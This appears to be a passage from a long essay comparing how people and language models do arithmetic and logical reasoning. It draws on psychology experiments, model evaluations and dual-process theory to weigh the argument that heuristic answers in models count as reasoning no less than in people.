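Another theory, the interacting neighbours model, is closer to what researchers have found in language models. In this theory, 7 × 4 strongly activates a unit for that pair of numbers and weakly activates units for similar pairs, such as 7 × 3. These units separately activate the tens digit and the last digit of their answers. The 2 in 28 gets support from nearby problems, whose answers include 20, 21 and 24, while the 7 in 72, the answer to 8 × 9, gets no such support.

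Domahs and colleagues tested this idea by asking students whether equations such as 8 × 4 = 36 were true, and analyzed data from 24 of them. Both 36 and 28 are multiples of 4 and differ from the right answer, 32, by four, but only 36 has the same tens digit as 32. Students found wrong answers like 36 harder to reject than ones like 28. Their brains' electrical activity also differed between the two kinds of wrong answer, in components associated with processing meaning, so the effect probably doesn't arise only when people read the digits or prepare to respond.

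If either theory is right, when a person "just remembers" that 8 × 4 is 32, many partial influences combine to produce the answer. This resembles a heuristic bundle, as interpretability researchers use the word "heuristic" for single neurons. It supports P1 only in that sense, because the person is not following rules of thumb that they could state or decide to drop.

### Rejecting an answer without working it out

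People can tell that some answers are wrong without knowing the right one. The product of two whole numbers is odd only if both numbers are odd, so 6 × 4 can't be 23. This rule doesn't exclude 22, and people usually reject equations like 6 × 4 = 23 faster than equations like 6 × 4 = 22, as Keha, Klotsvog and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*. People also find it easier to reject answers that are much too large or too small.

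This parity check is a heuristic in the strict sense. It uses only whether numbers are odd or even, so it rules out any answer with the wrong parity but misses wrong answers with the right parity, such as 6 × 4 = 22.

People seem to rely on the parity check more when retrieval is slow. Domahs and colleagues describe an experiment by Lemaire and Fayol in which participants used parity more on difficult problems and when the proposed answer appeared sooner after the problem. The results suggest a race between retrieval and the parity check, with retrieval often finishing first on easy problems and the parity check having time to affect the response on harder ones.

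Parity may also influence people who are not trying to do arithmetic. Keha and colleagues showed 55 students coloured equations and other strings of symbols and asked them only to name the colour. The students were slower for equations than for a row of identical digits, and slower for large multiplications than small ones. Wrong answers also slowed them more when their parity matched that of the correct answer, though this effect was fairly weak. Response times did not differ reliably between correct and incorrect equations, so there was no sign that the students had worked out or recalled the exact answer.

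Combining these checks doesn't always help more than using one. A multiple of 5 has to end in 0 or 5, which gives people another way to reject wrong answers. But Domahs and colleagues report that when Masse and Lemaire tested equations that broke both this rule and the parity rule, participants gained nothing from the second violation. Whether an answer belonged to one of the right multiplication tables and how far it was from the right answer did have separate, additive effects.

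P1 therefore holds for at least some of what people do when they check multiplications, but they may produce answers in a different way. For example, knowing that 6 × 4 is even is enough to rule out 23, but not to work out that the answer is 24.

### Choosing a strategy

People who can both recall and calculate need some way to choose between the two. Robert Siegler, a developmental psychologist, and his colleagues developed a computer simulation of how children choose. It links each problem to possible answers, some more strongly than others. The simulation first retrieves an answer from memory, and is more likely to retrieve one with a stronger link. It gives that answer only if the link's strength exceeds a confidence threshold. Otherwise it may try memory again, and eventually it falls back on a procedure such as counting.

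Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 80% of the total strength for 2 + 3 belongs to 5, while only 35% of the strength for 6 + 7 belongs to 13 and the rest is spread over answers such as 12 and 14. With a threshold of 50%, the simulation will usually recall 5 for the first problem. No answer to the second problem reaches the threshold, so the simulation has to count or break the problem into easier ones. Each time it works out 13, the link between 6 + 7 and 13 gets stronger, until it can recall the answer.

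In this model, one person can use different strategies for different problems, and for the same problem on different days. Siegler reports that the simulation chose strategies and improved in speed and accuracy much as children do. LeFevre and colleagues found that even when undergraduates retrieved an answer, they were slower on the problems that people most often solved in other ways. The model can explain this, because weak associations would both slow retrieval and lead people to use procedures more often.

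The confidence threshold is a heuristic, because a strong association suggests that an answer is right but doesn't guarantee it. A child who has thoroughly learned a wrong sum would state it confidently. So people may use a heuristic to choose between two methods even when one of the methods is exact.

An experiment by Metcalfe shows that an irrelevant cue can affect whether people retrieve an answer from memory or calculate it. Adults calculate more often when a problem is written in words, such as "six + seven", perhaps because it looks unfamiliar. Metcalfe had participants practise sums with some of these number words and then gave them new combinations of the same words. Participants reported retrieving the answers to these more often than for combinations of words they had not practised. This also happened when they had practised only choosing the larger of two numbers, which was very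 unlikely to teach them any sums. Familiar words seem to have encouraged people to trust their memory, although familiarity with the words was no evidence that they knew the answer.

Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, have begun to rebuild this theory as a small neural network with an architecture similar to that of language models. Shrager worked with Siegler on the original simulation. The network's use of finger-counting rises and then falls as its recall of sums improves, and practice at counting sometimes helps its addition and sometimes interferes with it. But Rahman and Shrager have yet to add adaptive strategy choice, and they built the network to imitate a theory of children's arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained on ordinary text has anything like a confidence threshold.

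### Do adults count to add 3 and 2?

Psychologists disagree about whether adults recall the answers to even the smallest additions. Most long assumed that children start by counting and come to remember the answers by adulthood. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) defend the view that adults may still count, but too fast to notice.

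On one version of this theory, a person adding 3 and 2 represents the 3 as three items and steps along the number sequence once for each, reaching 3, then does the same for the 2, reaching 5. Each step takes a few hundredths of a second, so the answer seems to come straight from memory. The process works only for numbers up to 4, because people can hold only about four items in attention at once.

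The main evidence comes from the 2016 experiment with Uittenhove, in which 90 adults solved all 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. The key analysis covered 51 people who said they almost always retrieved the answers to small sums. When the two numbers were different and no larger than 4, their response time rose by an average of 46 milliseconds for each extra unit in the sum. It didn't rise on larger problems with sums from 7 to 10. Counting takes longer for larger sums, which explains the rise on the small problems, and the limit of four items explains why the rise stops on the larger ones.

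Chen and Campbell object that the same data do not fit counting very well. Counting would take as many steps for 1 + 4 as for 2 + 3, yet participants were 48 milliseconds faster on 1 + 4. Campbell's interference model, which involves no counting, also closely predicted the pattern of times for the smallest problems (a correlation of 0.96). Chen and Campbell argue that participants reported their strategies only after a lot of practice, so some earlier answers that the researchers treated as retrieval probably came from slower, conscious procedures.

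The evidence from practice seems stronger still. People get faster at a procedure when they practise it, so they should also get faster at other problems that need it. This happens when they practise adding 0 or "alphabet arithmetic" such as B + 5 = G, which makes them count through the letters. But practising 4 + 3 does not make people faster at 3 + 2, which is what one would expect if they had memorised each sum separately.

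Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the difference between very small and somewhat larger problems disappears only because Chen and Campbell leave out sums of 9 and 10. They add that the interference model predicts a size effect for the larger group too, which didn't appear in the experiment. These are fair objections to the model, but Thevenot and Barrouillet don't address the practice results in their short reply.

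Other methods have not settled the matter. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, had 30 adults point to the answers to small sums on a number line while a tablet recorded the path of their finger. The finger first moved towards the larger number, then turned towards the answer. It turned later when the smaller number was bigger. This suggests that people start from the larger number and move along a mental number line, rather than counting out both numbers from the beginning. But answering on a number line may have encouraged them to think in terms of one.

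Studies of children disagree on whether they add by automated counting or by retrieving answers from memory. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that a brain area's response to the size of very small additions grows with age, and interprets this as support for automated counting. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 children and concluded that retrieval fits their results better. The studies may disagree partly because they look for a single method. In *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026), a simulated learner uses either counting or retrieval, depending on which it predicts will be faster, and its counting also speeds up with practice. The simulation reproduced data from adults who learned alphabet arithmetic over three weeks, and it still used both methods at the end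 of learning.

This dispute resembles the one over whether language models add by a bag of heuristics or by the Clock algorithm. Researchers can interpret the same response times as evidence of either a procedure or memory, just as they can interpret the same neurons as either heuristics or stages of an algorithm. Neither critics who complain that models have only memorised their small sums nor those who defend models can assume they know whether people calculate such sums or remember them.

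People also can't settle the question by reporting what they did. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, adults who say they remembered that 3 + 2 is 5 are honestly mistaken, much as Claude's account of carrying the 1 doesn't match its internal computation. Longer calculations are easier to report because people are usually aware of the intermediate steps.

### 36 + 59 in a person and in a model

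A person can solve 36 + 59 by computing 36 + 60 − 1, or by adding the tens and then the units. With the second method, they might add 50 to 36 to get 86, then add 9 to get 95. Metcalfe describes solving 28 + 13 this way. They still have to add the 9, perhaps by recalling that 6 + 9 is 15 or by adding 10 and subtracting 1. The whole calculation is an algorithm, and the person recalls some of its steps from memory.

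While adding the 9, the person must keep 86 in mind. Cragg and colleagues had children and adults solve additions by a prescribed strategy while monitoring a changing sequence, and concluded that people use working memory whichever strategy they follow. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two paths that Anthropic describes run in parallel, and neither includes 86 or 96 as a step on the way to 95. Neither Claude nor the person uses the column method, but the person works through a sequence of exact results, while Claude combines partial information about a single result.

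Claude needs an estimate of the answer's rough size to produce the answer, whereas a person who adds by tens and units doesn't, though they may use one afterwards to notice that 195 must be wrong. Human retrieval is a better comparison. In Campbell's model, answers of similar size compete, and in Llama3-8B, the neurons that respond to a range of results also promote answers close to the right one. The mechanisms may be similar, but researchers have switched off neurons in the language model and watched its accuracy fall, whereas they infer the competition in people mostly from response times and errors.

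Someone who works out 6 + 9 = 15 uses both digits of the result, the 5 for the units and the 1 for the tens, whereas Claude's last-digit path needs only the 5, because the size estimate supplies the rest. The interacting neighbours model is closer to Claude's method, since it too has separate, parallel processes for different parts of the answer. But it is a theory of multiplication, and its other process produces an exact tens digit, while Claude's other path produces something like "near 92".

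People and models also combine cues differently, at least in the cases researchers have tested. Masse and Lemaire's participants got no extra help from a second rule, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B the neurons for periods 2 and 5 contribute to the same answer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the participants judged multiplications and Llama produced sums. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people use Llama's method just because they know some of the same number facts.

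People and models both reuse pieces of knowledge across different problems, and this seems to be a deeper similarity. Chen and Campbell report that practising 2 × 3 helps people with 3 × 2 about as much as practising 3 × 2 itself does, and that adults often solve subtractions by using the matching additions. Claude uses its rule for adding 6 and 9 both to do explicit sums and to predict the year of a journal volume. But if Chen and Campbell are right that practising 4 + 3 doesn't help with 3 + 2, adults store these small sums one by one. Human memory would then be more like a table than Llama's 28 shared addition neurons are, at least for the smallest sums.

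A single error is a poor guide to the method behind it. Someone who rounds 36 + 59 to 36 + 60 and forgets to subtract 1 will answer 96, and someone who adds 1 instead will answer 97. But an answer of 85 could come from Claude's method with too low an estimate, or from a person who forgot to carry. Only a pattern of errors over many problems, or the intermediate steps, could distinguish the two. Response times, which psychologists rely on heavily, don't help with a model that answers in a single forward pass, because it runs through the same layers for every problem.

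The evidence from arithmetic therefore gives the parity argument less support than it may seem to. Human recall, with its many competing associations, most resembles how the models add, but it isn't obvious that someone who recalls that 8 × 4 is 32 is reasoning at all. Someone who turns 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 − 1 is clearly reasoning, but by an exact method. The cases that best support P1 thus tend to weaken P2, the premise that people are reasoning when they answer by heuristics. The parity argument needs more exceptions like the person who picks 95 from a multiple-choice list by its size and last digit, who deliberately combines two partial cues and does seem to be reasoning.

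## How content and wording affect logical reasoning in people and models

Logic offers better examples than arithmetic of people using heuristics. Whether an argument is valid depends on its form, so a reasoner who works from the form should give the same answer whether the argument is about footballers or gardeners. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people don't meet this standard. Critics of language models use it as one of their main tests, and if a model's answer changes with the subject or the wording, they conclude that the model was matching patterns and not reasoning. Højer's case against the word "reasoning" relies on the same standard.

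### Four cards and a believable conclusion

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. A participant sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and is given the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The right choice is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if there is anything other than a 3 on the back, and the 7 card breaks it if there is a D on the back. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 as well. Most of Wason's participants chose D, but they were much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of people choose the right pair in tasks of this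 kind. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even undergraduate mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of their answers right.

Many more people solve the puzzle when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The logic is the same as before, and the correct answer is to check the "beer" and "16" cards.

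One explanation of the usual mistake is matching bias, the tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. Psychologists can test for it by adding a "not" to the rule. If the rule is that a card with a D does *not* have a 3 on the other side, then D and 3 are the right cards to pick, because a D with a 3 would break the rule. People still tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions, which are now the right ones. Matching is a heuristic in the strict sense, since it ignores part of the rule and works only in some cases. An experimenter who used only the version with "not" might wrongly conclude that the participants had reasoned logically.

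Belief bias is a content effect that appears when people judge syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues give this example: all students read; some people who read also write essays; therefore some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People often accept it anyway. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays", because they don't believe its conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues report that in a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants called invalid syllogisms valid about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Participants also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

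### The same problems for people and models

To compare people and models fairly, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They gave them to five models and to 625 people in the UK, each of whom answered one question from each of three tasks. Another 360 people did only the Wason task, with a bonus of 50p for a correct answer. The models included Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so their scores are now out of date. But few later studies have tested people and models under such similar conditions.

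The first task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The second completion follows, although it is false in the real world. People and models did well on this task, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy.

People and every model showed clear belief bias in the second task, judging syllogisms. Most of their errors came from accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Validity affected the answers of people and three of the models more when the conclusion was unbelievable, but Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 showed no such difference.

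In the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People did not do significantly better than that overall, even with the bonus. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models also did better on realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five. Unlike the slowest people, two of the larger models also beat chance on arbitrary rules.

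The similarities extended to individual problems in the first two tasks, where the models tended to be more confident about the problems that people answered faster. But people and models made different mistakes on the Wason task. People mostly chose the two cards that matched the rule. The models did this less often, and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F in Wason's version. The researchers warn that their scoring method somewhat affected which mistakes the models made. Still, an experimenter who looked only at whether realistic rules helped would have missed this difference.

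### How newer models do

Some newer models have almost no belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of them correctly, and its accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. Three other models also had gaps of less than two points. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 47 points.

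The large gaps probably exaggerate belief bias, because Poddar and colleagues grouped their many syllogisms with made-up words, such as "All blargs are zimons", with the arguments that have unbelievable conclusions. Based on their totals, a model that called every argument invalid would score 78% where logic and belief supposedly agree and 26% where they conflict, a gap of 52 points even though it ignores content. Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of the valid arguments as valid, so most of its gap could come from a habit of answering "invalid". The near-perfect scores are not affected, since a model that gets almost everything right can't have much belief bias or a strong habit of answering "invalid".

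The Wason task still produces large content effects in models that do well on it. Abe and colleagues compared arbitrary rules with rules about what people must do, such as a rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 problems about what people must do but only 70% of those with arbitrary rules. Qwen 3 32B solved 99% and 60%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B solved 18% and 13%. The best of these models clearly did better on arbitrary rules than the 10% or less that psychologists report for people. This comparison is loose because three quarters of the problems contained a "not", and Abe and colleagues did not test people on the problems.

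The results also included errors that look like human matching bias. When the "then" part of a rule about what people must do directly named an unnecessary card, Llama 3.3 70B chose that card 62.5% of the time. When the "then" part contained a "not", so that the unnecessary card no longer matched its wording, the model never chose that card.

### When keeping to the form is the mistake

A reasoner should sometimes use a statement's content as well as its form. If Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and Paul doesn't mow it, most listeners conclude that he didn't get the money. If she says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John isn't hungry, listeners shouldn't conclude that there is no pizza. The two sentences have the same form, so listeners need their knowledge of lawns, money and pizza to interpret them differently.

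*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical cases, the "if" part was false, and the question was whether Paul got the money or whether there was pizza. People gave the expected "no" about the money more than 88% of the time, but the expected "yes" about the pizza only 57% of the time.

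Most models treated both kinds of sentence alike. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closely followed formal logic, in which "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Eight others read every "if" as "if and only if", so they scored well on cases like the lawn example and poorly on cases like the pizza example. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave the expected answer in 97% of the former and 17% of the latter. Models trained for reasoning did no better than the rest.

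Morosi and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if it matches the conversational meaning. In formal logic, Mary's promise leaves open whether Paul got the money for some other reason, so a model that declined to conclude anything would be logically correct but counted as inaccurate. The researchers acknowledge that many of the models are reliable with formal logic, but object that the models apply a fixed rule where people take the context into account.

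Critics who use the Wason task or syllogisms make the opposite complaint, that models let content interfere with applying a rule. A model could satisfy both groups by using content when, and only when, it matters to the question. That is a sensible requirement, but the people in these experiments don't fully meet it either. They accept believable conclusions that don't follow, and missed the expected reading of the pizza sentence in about two cases out of five.

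### Changed names, changed numbers and five small kiwis

Much of the current argument about wording goes back to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school mathematics, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, and had 25 models answer with a chain of thought.

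Scores varied between versions, and they varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Most models did better on the original questions than on typical new versions, perhaps because their training data included the originals. For some, such as GPT-4o, the difference was negligible. Scores fell further when the researchers added clauses that required more steps.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on math problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered every model's score, in one case by more than 65%. Showing a model eight worked versions of the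 same question without the clause usually didn't help. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

GSM-Symbolic says that one would not expect the scores of a grade-school student who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only names change. But the paper did not test any students, and some variation is inevitable. Someone with a steady 85% chance of getting each question right would typically score about 16 points higher on the best of fifty 100-question tests than on the worst. The gap was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence, and the drop in accuracy from the original questions matters more.

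*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined that drop in 20 models and found it statistically significant in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several models. People also make more mistakes with larger numbers, so this part of the decline doesn't point to a reasoning failure unique to models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

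The kiwi result is harder to explain away, but it is also harder to follow up because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release those questions. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) had to recreate them. It also added control questions with neutral extra clauses of the same length, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a misleading clause from that of a longer question. Scores on the recreated questions are not directly comparable with the 2024 scores, and the published comparison still lacks human scores on the same variants.

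There is some evidence that clauses like the one about small kiwis also mislead people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people short everyday scenarios. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Since the coffee isn't on the stove, the better answer is "colder", and 79% chose it. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

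Rather than reasoning badly, people may have assumed that nobody would mention the stove unless it had something to do with the stew, much as listeners assume that Paul gets paid only if he mows. But a model that subtracts the small kiwis may be relying on a similar regularity, because school word problems rarely include unnecessary numbers. A critic who excuses people on these grounds has to explain why the same excuse doesn't apply to models.

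### Practice for people, and an alphabet out of order

Experimenters can also change the verdict by changing the conditions of a test. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four GPT-2 models on sentences like this. The models were almost perfect without the phrase "near the cabinets". With it, they did worse than chance on the inner verb when the nouns went from plural to singular to plural, as they do here, systematically preferring "hold" to "holds".

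*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in Italian that provided the human data for the comparison. Both people and an older type of network made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. The problem was less severe in people, who stayed above chance on the long inner dependencies where the network fell below it.

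Millière and Rathkopf describe an exchange in which Andrew Lampinen objected in 2023 to a later comparison by Lakretz's group. The people in that comparison had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. This result removes the reason for thinking that language models in general can't handle such sentences, though it doesn't prove that the GPT-2 models could have.

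Another dispute is about letter-string analogies. If A B C becomes A B E, then M N O should become M N Q, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that models could match or beat the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell then put the alphabet in a different order. If it began Q, D, X, M, for instance, the letter two places after D would be M. The models did much worse, so Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

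Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models couldn't do reliably without running a computer program. On this view, a model might understand the analogy but fail at the counting, much as Llama 3.1 8B could add the months correctly and then name the wrong month. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the list on the page.

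A counting failure doesn't matter if the test is meant to show whether the model grasps that one string changes as another does. But if the test is meant to show whether the model can apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar order, keeping track of the order seems to be part of the ability being tested. Giving the model a program to count with would help to locate the failure, but a pass would then show what the model and the program can do together.

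### A double standard in the models' favour

Unequal conditions can also make models look better than they are. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) accuse Hu and colleagues of making such an unequal comparison in a dispute about grammar. In 2023, Dentella's group had asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether individual sentences were grammatically correct. The people did better than the models, which tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence and often changed their answers when asked again.

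Hu and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, like "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability, rather than asking it for a judgment. By this measure, the models did almost perfectly, and the researchers described the models' command of grammar as human-like.

Leivada and colleagues object that people had judged one sentence at a time, while the models were scored on how they ranked two. To make the comparison equal, they looked for the probability cut-off that best separated all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones. Even the best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another, close to the 59% and 56% the same models had scored when answering questions. The results for 13 other models ranged from 55% to 61%.

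A single probability cut-off is a severe test, because a sentence's probability also depends on its topic and how common its words are. A correct sentence about something obscure can be less probable than an incorrect one about something ordinary. Leivada and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people can judge a sentence without seeing the other sentence in its pair, so a model that needs both already differs from people. This is a good reason not to call the models' judgments human-like, but a weaker reason to say that the models haven't learned the grammatical rule, since the pairs are designed to isolate that rule.

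The two sides mean different things by equal treatment. Leivada and colleagues want people and models to do the same task. Millière and Rathkopf want the task's incidental demands to be equally light for both, so they defend comparing probabilities, which spares the model from having to answer a question about grammar. These aims conflict whenever something easy for people is hard for a model. If both are given the same task, an experimenter may mistake the model's difficulty with the question for ignorance of the grammar. Comparing probabilities avoids that problem, but the experimenter may then credit the model with a skill it can't use when asked.

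### Shared errors and shared processes

Studdiford and Lupyan apply the parity argument to sensitivity to irrelevant content, and their experiments support the comparison. People were right 71% of the time. The scenarios that were difficult across 46 models were largely the ones that people found difficult. People tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a problem again, so carelessness can't explain all of them.

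The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause of the resemblance. They found some attention heads that respond mostly to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain is north of Ali, and others that respond mostly to the relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads in Gemma 4 12B made its answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads affected the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. So the model represented abstract relations, but they weren't what made its answers resemble people's.

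Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also rely heavily on matching patterns. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since they did not switch off any process in people. They also found that the most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, largely by avoiding mistakes that people made. The strongest models may not rely on whatever the weaker ones share with people.

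Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in models. Models may have copied bad inferences from text that people wrote, or they may have learned, as people do, to rely on what is usually true because it helps with most problems. If they copied the errors, we can learn about the training data from their resemblance to people, but very little about how people think. The second origin would make the resemblance more interesting, but even then people and models could have adapted to the same world through different mechanisms.

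A content effect doesn't rule out a general procedure either. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found a three-stage circuit for syllogisms in language models, along with other attention heads that carry beliefs and disturb the circuit's results. A model like this would have some competence in logic that its performance doesn't always show. Someone who saw only its answers might not be able to tell it from a model that judged every argument by whether the conclusion sounded true.

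Models share only some human biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models on 30 problems from research on human cognitive biases. Except on anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, the models mostly erred in the opposite direction from people. Models that reason at length were no less biased than related models that don't.

Belief bias and matching bias support P1 much more strongly than mental arithmetic did, because many people answer these problems by heuristics in the strict sense. P2 is still doubtful for some of these people. Someone who accepts an argument just because its conclusion sounds true has hardly reasoned about it. But a mathematician who picks the wrong card may have thought hard about the problem, and nobody would conclude from the mistake that mathematicians can't reason. A critic therefore can't infer that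 a model doesn't reason just because its answers change with the content.

Similar mistakes aren't enough to establish P3, though, and Studdiford and Lupyan mention one difference that may matter. A person who thinks a painting to the north moves to the south when they turn around can also recognize the error on reflection.

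## Dual-process theories and what they say about heuristic answers

People can give a wrong answer and then see the mistake when they think again. Many psychologists explain this with dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. These theories might help a critic of language models defend E2 without a double standard. The critic could say that only slow thinking is reasoning, in people and models alike, and that models have only the quick kind.

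Daniel Kahneman popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for the two kinds of processing. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2. Stanovich had introduced the "System" labels but came to think they wrongly imply that the brain has exactly two systems.

### Defining features and typical ones

Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever something triggers it, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processing depends on working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs. For example, someone planning for a late train has to imagine that the train is late without coming to believe it.

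Psychologists have attached many other features to the two types. Evans and Stanovich count only the first two rows of this table as part of the definition.

| Status | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Does not require working memory | Requires working memory |
| Defining | Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Typical | Fast | Slow |
| Typical | Parallel | Serial |
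| Typical | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Typical | Associative | Rule-based |
| Typical | Biased | Correct by the usual standard |

So an answer's speed or accuracy doesn't show whether it came from Type 1 or Type 2 processing. An expert's practised judgment can be Type 1 and correct, and someone who carefully applies the wrong formula makes a Type 2 mistake.

In Evans and Stanovich's theory, Type 1 processing produces a default answer, which Type 2 processing may then change. Whether it does depends partly on how right the first answer feels. People who feel confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

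Belief bias provides some of the best evidence for the theory. When people have to answer quickly, or remember something else while answering, they rely more on whether a conclusion is believable and judge its validity less accurately. If these conditions only made the task harder, we would expect people to guess more, which would weaken the influence of both belief and logic. People who do well on tests of cognitive ability resist belief bias better, but only when the instructions tell them to reason logically.

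### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

*Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* mentions one explanation for the mistake, which is that $1.10 splits so naturally into $1 and 10 cents that many people can't resist answering 10 cents. Subtracting $1 from $1.10 would also be correct if the bat cost $1 rather than $1 *more than the ball*. Subtracting the known amount from the total is therefore a heuristic in the strict sense, since it ignores those last four words and works whenever they are absent.

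On Evans and Stanovich's account, 10 cents is the default answer, and Type 2 processing has to reject it and then find a better one. People can fail at either stage. In eight experiments with 7,766 participants in total, researchers told some people that the answer was not 10 cents. This hint raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 23 percentage points, but many of the people who received it, and in some of the experiments most, still got the problem wrong. Those people can't have failed just because they trusted their first thought.

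### Whether a Type 1 answer counts as reasoning

Evans and Stanovich mostly reserve the word "reasoning" for Type 2 processing. In their account, Type 1 processes supply default responses, and "higher order reasoning processes" may then intervene. They also contrast answers that come from belief with answers that come from reasoning. By this usage, someone who blurts out "10 cents" in response to the bat-and-ball problem hasn't reasoned, and neither has someone who has seen so many similar puzzles that "5 cents" comes to mind at once.

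Other dual-process theorists use the word "reasoning" more broadly. Steven Sloman, who thinks the two processes run side by side, called his 1996 paper *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, although one of his systems works by association. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, question the popular idea that sound reasoning requires slow thinking to correct fast thinking, so for them a fast answer can be sound reasoning.

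These psychologists disagree about many findings, but no experiment could show which of them uses the word "reasoning" correctly. Dual-process theory therefore can neither establish nor refute P2, the premise that people are reasoning when they answer by heuristics. A critic who adopts the narrow usage and applies it to everyone avoids the double standard. That critic must then say that an adult who recalls that 8 × 4 is 32 isn't reasoning, which doesn't seem hard to accept.

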